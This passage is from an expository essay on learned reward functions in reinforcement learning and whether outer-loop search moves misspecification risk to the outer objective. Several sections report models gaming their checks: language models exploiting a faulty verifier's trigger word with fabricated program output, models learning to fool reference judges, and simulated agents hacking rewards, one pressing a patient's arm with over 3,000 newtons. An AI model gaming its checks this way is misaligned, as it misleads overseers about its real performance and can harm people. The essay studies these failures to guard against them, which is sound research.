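If both error rates are 20 per cent, accuracies of 70 and 80 per cent give scores of 62 and 68 per cent. The better model still scores higher, but the smaller difference takes more data to detect. Gupta and Joshi (2026), who review 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers*, cite an experiment that reversed the rewards for 40 per cent of questions. One model still reached 72.0 per cent on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9 per cent without errors. Another model in the experiment collapsed when only 30 per cent were reversed, so tolerance for random errors varies.

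Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, tested naturally imperfect verifiers by training small language models on medical, legal and financial questions with different language models as judges. An inexpensive judge, Gemma 4 26B, produced models that scored on average within 0.01 of those trained with the best judge tested, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Its grading cost 98.8 per cent less than that of the much stronger judges used for the final evaluation. How well a judge agreed with those stronger judges only roughly predicted training results. One model trained with itself as judge ended up worse than before training, even though that judge agreed with the stronger ones fairly well. Plesner and colleagues did not specifically test for errors that a model could learn to exploit, so their results do not show that a cheap judge is safe from such exploitation.

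In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested such errors on arithmetic problems with known answers. Random errors mostly delayed learning. In another condition, the verifier accepted any response containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model added it to mostly correct reasoning, and accuracy levelled off at 64.3 per cent, according to Gupta and Joshi. When the word was "python", the model wrote imitation program output with made-up answers, and accuracy fell to 0.6 per cent. A model trained with a correct verifier reached 85.6 per cent.

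The initial error rate did not predict the damage to the final result. In one comparison, the verifier accepted wrong answers within a certain distance of the correct one. Accepting wrong answers on only one side of the correct one halved the range of accepted errors but made the final result worse, because the model learned to guess consistently too high or too low.

These experiments have one loop, but they suggest that the errors to look for in an outer objective are those that agents can trigger. Such errors change which reward is selected, while random scoring errors average out over many lifetimes. If a few robots happen to trigger an error by covering their sensors during ordinary exploration, the outer loop can exploit it just by favouring the rewards that make this behaviour more frequent.

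### Held-out tasks, early stopping and audits

Testing on held-out tasks exposes rewards that were selected because of lucky scores or that fit only their training tasks. In the example with 1,000 candidates, the selected reward would average 2.3 in a fresh test instead of 4.6. Such testing works only if nobody uses the fresh scores to choose between candidates. It would not reveal that the robot earns reward by covering the sensor, since the robot would cover it in new rooms too.

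Stopping the search early limits how far it can exploit an error. Gao and colleagues found that penalising a language model for moving away from its starting point had much the same effect as stopping early. The penalty did not improve the gold score available at a given distance, though they warn that this may depend on their settings. Karwowski and colleagues derived a stopping rule that provably prevents the fall. Given an upper limit $\theta$ on the angle between the measured and true rewards, the rule stops the search when the measured reward gained per unit of movement drops below $\sin\theta$ times the length of the measured reward's direction vector. With the correct angle of 45 degrees, the robot in the chores example would stop at one room and one bin. In their experiments, the rule always prevented the fall but lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending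 on the environment. The guarantee fails if the designer underestimates the angle.

Designers can also prevent the search from changing how its results are scored. *Progress over Points* (2025) describes a search for programs that train a small language model faster. The evaluation replaces each program's own loss function with a standard one and sets the training data, test data and text length. These controls would not protect a sensor that a robot can physically reach.

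To correct errors in the metric, the designer needs a second source of information. Egashira and colleagues alternated their faulty verifier with a correct one. Using the correct verifier every tenth step was mostly enough to stop accuracy from levelling off, but preventing a collapse required using it every second step. Even then, the model usually kept producing the trigger alongside correct reasoning. Moya and colleagues instead checked a sample of accepted responses and used the results to correct the training updates. In their language-model experiment, this reversed a decline in correctness. The designer of the cleaning robot could similarly inspect the floors after a few lifetimes.

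If those inspections become part of the score, the outer loop will also favour behaviour that fools the inspector. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which language models trained with stronger judges learned to write responses that also fooled the model used as the final reference.

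## Does learning the reward remove the risk of misspecification or move it?

A sceptic can argue that learning the reward leaves a designer no safer than writing it by hand:

1. People still choose the outer objective and the training tasks, and they make mistakes in both.
2. The learned reward inherits these mistakes, because the outer loop keeps whatever raises the score.
3. A long search over rewards finds behaviour that exploits the mistakes.
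4. The risk has therefore only moved one level up, from the reward to the outer objective.

The first three claims are mostly right, but they do not justify the word "only" in the fourth. They show where mistakes remain, but do not compare them with the mistakes the designer would have made in a hand-written reward.

### Who chooses the outer objective

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides reward hacking into two overlapping kinds: exploiting a flawed scoring rule, and exploiting a bug or missing constraint in the environment. Designers usually fix the first by changing the score and the second by changing the environment. An outer loop does neither, because it uses the score and environment the designer supplies. If a simulated robot can exploit a physics bug to launch itself forwards, the outer loop will favour rewards that teach the robot to do so.

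Some researchers try to automate the choice of objective as well. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) points out that systems in which language models write reward functions still depend on metrics made by people. Its own system, LEARN-Opt, derives the metrics from a written description of the task and raw data on the agent's runs. A person still has to write the description. If the description of a robot that scratches a patient's arm leaves out how much force is acceptable, the language model has to guess.

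Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, considers agents that choose their own goals. A *subjective function* is a higher-level objective that depends on the agent's own internal state and not on an external task. Gershman's example is the expected prediction error

$$U_g(s)=V_g(s)-\hat V_g(s)$$

where $V_g(s)$ is the return the agent will actually get from state $s$ if it pursues goal $g$, and $\hat V_g(s)$ is its current estimate. The agent prefers goals that will turn out better than it expects, and loses interest in a goal once it can predict the result. This also protects it from a form of self-deception. An agent that could choose any reward might make every state maximally rewarding, but it would soon learn to predict those rewards, and $U_g$ would fall to zero.

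According to Gershman, meta-learned rewards and losses also avoid this collapse, but by tying the learned objective to a measure of task performance. He concludes that they are not truly subjective, because the standard of success comes from outside the agent. Designers use the method for this tie, but it also passes on every error in the measure. Without it, nobody would need to specify a task, but there would be little reason to expect the agent's goals to suit the designer, and Gershman has not yet turned his proposal into a practical algorithm. The sceptic's first claim therefore holds for any system that is supposed to do what a particular person wants.

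### The bicycle that rode in circles

Learning the reward moves the risk of misspecification when the error is in the outer objective, but not when it is in the hints that designers add to a reward. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) gave their simulated cyclist such a hint, a bonus for riding towards the goal. The cyclist collected the bonus by circling its starting point at a distance of 20 to 50 metres.

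Suppose the cyclist earns one point per metre of progress towards a goal 1,000 metres away, loses nothing for moving away from it, and rides in a circle with a radius of 30 metres. On each lap, it gets about 60 metres closer and then 60 metres further away, and earns 60 points. After 17 laps it has earned more than it would have by riding straight to the goal.

An outer objective that gives 1 for arriving and 0 otherwise scores this cyclist 0. If the outer loop can add a penalty of $p$ points per metre for riding away, a lap earns $60(1-p)$ points. With $p=0.9$, circling earns more points than arriving only after 167 laps, which may take longer than an episode, and with $p=1$ a lap earns nothing. The outer loop would therefore move towards a penalty that fixes the designer's mistake. However, as with any sparse objective, it gets no useful signal until at least one cyclist arrives.

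Potential-based shaping prevents this mistake without any search, and Ng and colleagues traced several well-known shaping failures to rewards that did not have that form. But designers often have advice that is hard to express as a potential. A 2015 method was presented as a way to convert any advice into potential-based shaping without changing the optimal policy. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) found an error in the method's proof and showed that bad advice could lead the agent to a worse policy. The original experiments had not revealed the problem because they used only good advice. An outer loop scores the agent's behaviour, so it would penalise such a failure regardless of the proof. Behboudian and colleagues proposed a simpler solution in which the agent follows the advice at first and the advice's influence fades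 to zero during training.

### Judging results instead of steps

The best argument for learning the reward is that people can often recognise a good result more reliably than they can score each step towards it. A hand-written reward has to be frequent enough for an agent to learn from, so designers add guesses about how to succeed, a practice called reward shaping. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) examined 19 papers on self-driving cars and reported with high confidence that 13 used reward shaping. For example, their rewards penalised the car for leaving the centre of its lane or changing lanes. A car trained this way may hesitate to move over for a cyclist.

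The designer can evaluate the outer objective at the end of an episode or lifetime instead of at every step, because the agent trains on the learned reward in the meantime. Each evaluation can also take more effort. A person who inspects the floors after each of 100 cleaning runs makes 100 judgements, while a reward for every step of those runs might have to cover a million situations. The designer can spend the saved effort on checking what matters, including side effects that no cheap sensor measures.

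This advantage shrinks as the outer loop needs more evaluations. Zheng and colleagues needed at least 25,000 lifetimes to learn the reward for Empty Rooms. Inspecting each one for a minute would take more than 400 hours, so a designer would probably use an automatic score instead. DERL's single-formula search needed only 128 training runs, few enough for a person to examine them all.

An objective that specifies only results can also leave out part of what the designer wants. In Sorg's example, a car whose objective is simply to arrive without crashing drives on the hard shoulder. A penalty for leaving the lane would have prevented this. Staying in the lane is partly a guess about how to drive well and partly something the designer wants, so a sparse objective that removes bad guesses can also remove parts of the goal.

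### Learning how far to trust a hint

Gupta and colleagues built an outer loop that decides how much weight to give a designer's hints. Their method, BARFI, trains the agent on

$$r_\eta(s,a)=f_\eta(s,a)+w_\eta(s)\,r^{\text{obj}}(s,a)+v_\eta(s)\,r^{\text{hint}}(s,a)$$

where $f_\eta$ is a new reward term and the weights $w_\eta$ and $v_\eta$ can differ from state to state. The outer objective is the objective return of the trained agent minus a penalty on the discount factor used in the agent's training. The penalty favours rewards that work even for a short-sighted agent, which means rewards that show quickly whether an action was good. BARFI computes the outer gradient by implicit differentiation.

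Gupta and colleagues tested it with good and bad hints. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole, the hint rewards copying either a good policy or a very poor one. In MountainCar, where the agent drives out of a valley, the hint rewards either copying a good policy or moving fast, which is only partly useful. The table gives average performance.

| Training reward | CartPole, good hint | CartPole, bad hint | MountainCar, good hint | MountainCar, speed hint |
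|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARFI | 487.2 | 475.5 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Objective reward plus hint | 498.9 | 9.0 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Objective reward plus shaping from the hint | 9.0 | 500.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Simply adding the hint worked slightly better than BARFI when the hint was good and failed completely when it was bad. BARFI did well in both cases. Shaping gave strange results because these hints depend on actions, which the original guarantee does not cover. If the agent gets a bonus $c$ for every recommended action, the shaped reward for continuing to follow the advice is $\gamma c-c$, which is negative. Shaping therefore discouraged the good policy and, in CartPole, the bad one too.

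In a grid world, the designer added a bonus of 50 for entering the central cell to an objective reward of 100 for reaching the goal. An agent could collect the bonus repeatedly. BARFI learned a weight that turned the bonus into a penalty. The table doesn't include an agent trained on the objective reward alone, so it doesn't show how much better BARFI is than simply removing the bonus.

All of these tests assume that the objective reward is right. Gupta and colleagues define a hint as misspecified if adding it changes which policy is best for the objective reward, so this definition doesn't cover errors in the objective itself. In their HalfCheetah experiment, the objective reward was forward movement, and the hint was a penalty for using force at the joints. When they made the penalty four times larger, only BARFI and a variant of it learned to run. If the designer had also cared about saving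 energy, the outer loop would still have optimized only for forward movement, because the energy goal was in the hint and not in the objective.

### Does the search find the errors?

The sceptic's third claim is partly empirical. The sensor-covering robot shows how an outer loop could exploit a faulty score, and Krueger and colleagues found that some outer loops brought out unwanted behaviour in simple learners. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) provides evidence from larger simulated tasks. It compares systems that automate a process people have long done by hand. In these systems, a language model writes several reward functions, the system trains an agent on each, and the model revises the code based on the results.

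Each task has a *reference reward*, which serves as the benchmark score. Some systems use it to choose between candidates, while others use a model that judges images of the agent's behaviour. Two of the researchers watched recordings and rated whether the agents completed the task and whether they did so naturally. Their completion ratings correlated well with the benchmark score on simple robot-arm tasks (0.78), but poorly on tasks that assist a patient (0.36) and on humanoid movement (0.26).

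On the humanoid walking and crawling tasks, nine of 67 trained policies earned more than 75 per cent of the reference reward, and the raters found all nine unnatural. The researchers also wrote policies that hopped backwards or rocked in place and earned comparable scores, so the reference reward was misspecified. In another task, a policy scored well for scratching a patient's itch even though the robot at one point pressed on the patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. A separate reward based on human preferences gave this policy a poor score.

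Crushing a patient's arm is a failure, even if an unnatural walk is not necessarily one, so the study supports the claim that search can exploit serious errors in the outer objective. It is weaker evidence that the outer loop makes such exploitation more likely, since an agent trained directly on the reference reward might exploit the same errors. Systems that never used the reference reward also failed to produce consistently natural behaviour. The researchers suspect that image-based judges miss things that people also struggle to see on video, such as contact force.

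### The written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, try to reduce the harm from a wrong objective instead of assuming that it is right. Sorg's methods correct for the limits of the agent. Inverse reward design corrects for the limits of the designer, who writes a reward with certain situations in mind and forgets others. The robot treats the written reward $\tilde w$ as evidence about the true reward $w^*$, according to the model

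$$P(\tilde w\mid w^*)\propto\exp\big(\beta\,w^{*\top}\tilde\phi\big)$$

Here $\tilde\phi$ lists the average features of the behaviour that $\tilde w$ produces in the training environment, such as time spent on grass or dirt, and $\beta$ measures how skilled the designer is. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward.

Suppose the training map has no lava. The entry for lava in $\tilde\phi$ is then zero whatever reward the designer writes, so the true weight on lava does not affect the formula. Rewards that penalize lava remain as probable as they were before the designer wrote anything. The robot samples rewards from this distribution and plans for the worst one at each step, which keeps it away from lava.

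In tests on maps with 5 per cent lava, robots that reasoned this way entered the lava less often than robots that took the written reward literally. The method also helped when two sensors gave matching readings throughout training but conflicting readings on lava, because the robot then went to targets that both sensors identified. The method was less effective when a classifier had already labelled the terrain as one of the familiar types. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot this cautious would also avoid unfamiliar things that are valuable, such as a pot of gold.

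A designer could treat an outer objective as evidence in the same way, which would help when agents meet situations that the training tasks did not include. It would not help with the covered sensor, because the method assumes that the written reward leads to good behaviour in training, or, as *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) puts it, that the designer has approximately solved the reward design problem. If the robot covered its sensor throughout training and nobody looked, the method would count this behaviour as evidence of what the designer wanted, so somebody has to check the training behaviour before the inference is safe.

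### A reward that nobody wrote

Learning the reward also creates risks that the sceptic's argument leaves out. When a hand-written reward causes trouble, its designer can usually explain what each term was for, but nobody can explain what each weight in a reward network is for, even though the network may influence an agent just as strongly.

Jenner and Gleave argue that designers should check learned rewards before deployment, so it matters for safety whether people can understand them. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* lists several approaches to explaining rewards, including training a decision tree to imitate a reward network. It also cites experiments on how much mental effort people need to understand explanations of simple linear rewards. But Michaud and colleagues concluded that existing tools are a poor way to predict whether a reward will work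 in a new environment. The tools can show that the reward's output will change there, though many such changes don't affect the policy an agent learns.

Rewards written as code by a language model are easier to check. Most of those in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* are weighted sums of terms, such as one for reaching a button and one for pressing it. A careful reader could notice that a reward for scratching an arm has no limit on force. But the code is a safeguard only if someone reads it with that danger in mind.

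Once the outer loop stops, nothing corrects the reward when an agent trains on it in a new environment. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how badly an agent can then perform because of a small error in the reward. The paper's example has three states. With illustrative numbers, an agent waits in a common state for 98 steps on average, passes through an intermediate state with a reward of −1, reaches a goal with a reward of 20, and returns to the common state. It earns an average of 19 points every 100 steps, or 0.19 per step.

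Suppose the learned reward gives 1 point for the intermediate state instead of taking 1 away, because that state leads to the goal. If the agent cannot stop there, it behaves as before, and the extra reward may help it learn. The outer loop therefore doesn't detect the error. But if the agent can stay in the intermediate state in another environment, staying earns it a learned reward of 1 per step, compared with 0.21 for going round. Its objective reward then falls to $-1$ per step, the worst possible average.

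Marklund and colleagues prove that mixing even a little of a state's value into its reward leads to this result if the goal is valuable enough and the wait is long enough. Their theorem covers only this small example, but the error is natural for learned rewards, because one of the main ways they help a bounded agent is by rewarding useful intermediate states, as with the key in Key-Box.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) raises a related concern about trained networks that themselves search for ways to achieve an objective. It calls such a network a *mesa-optimiser* and the algorithm that trained it the *base optimiser*. It warns that safety properties of the base optimiser may not carry over to the mesa-optimiser. A separate learned reward makes part of this problem easier because researchers can test the function the agent trains on. A recurrent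 policy such as RL² has no separate reward function to test. Even with a learned reward, the trained policy may behave in new situations in ways that the reward would score poorly.

### An experiment to separate the two views

The two sides disagree mainly about whether the outer objective matches the designer's wishes better than a hand-written reward would, and whether it still does after a long search has exploited its errors. They also disagree about how often people will examine the resulting behaviour and how far from the training tasks they will use the reward.

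The patient-assistance tasks would suit an experiment on this, because they have both a reference reward and a separate reward based on human preferences. The reference reward could be the outer objective, and the preference reward could stand in for the designer's wishes. Researchers would keep the preference reward hidden until the end. Several people would first write rewards by hand. Some agents would train on these rewards as written, others on versions that an outer loop had tuned for ten to several thousand rounds, and others directly on the reference reward. Every group would get the same total experience, including any used by the outer loop.

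If the tuned rewards kept a higher hidden score than the hand-written ones however long the search ran, learning the reward would have reduced the risk on these tasks. If their hidden score rose and then fell below that of the hand-written ones, the sceptic would be right about these tasks. The agents trained directly on the reference reward would show whether its errors cause the same harm without an outer loop. Researchers could then freeze all the rewards and train new agents with them on altered tasks, such as ones with a stronger robot arm. If only the tuned rewards lost their advantage there, the problem would lie in what the outer loop had learned, not in the score it had used.
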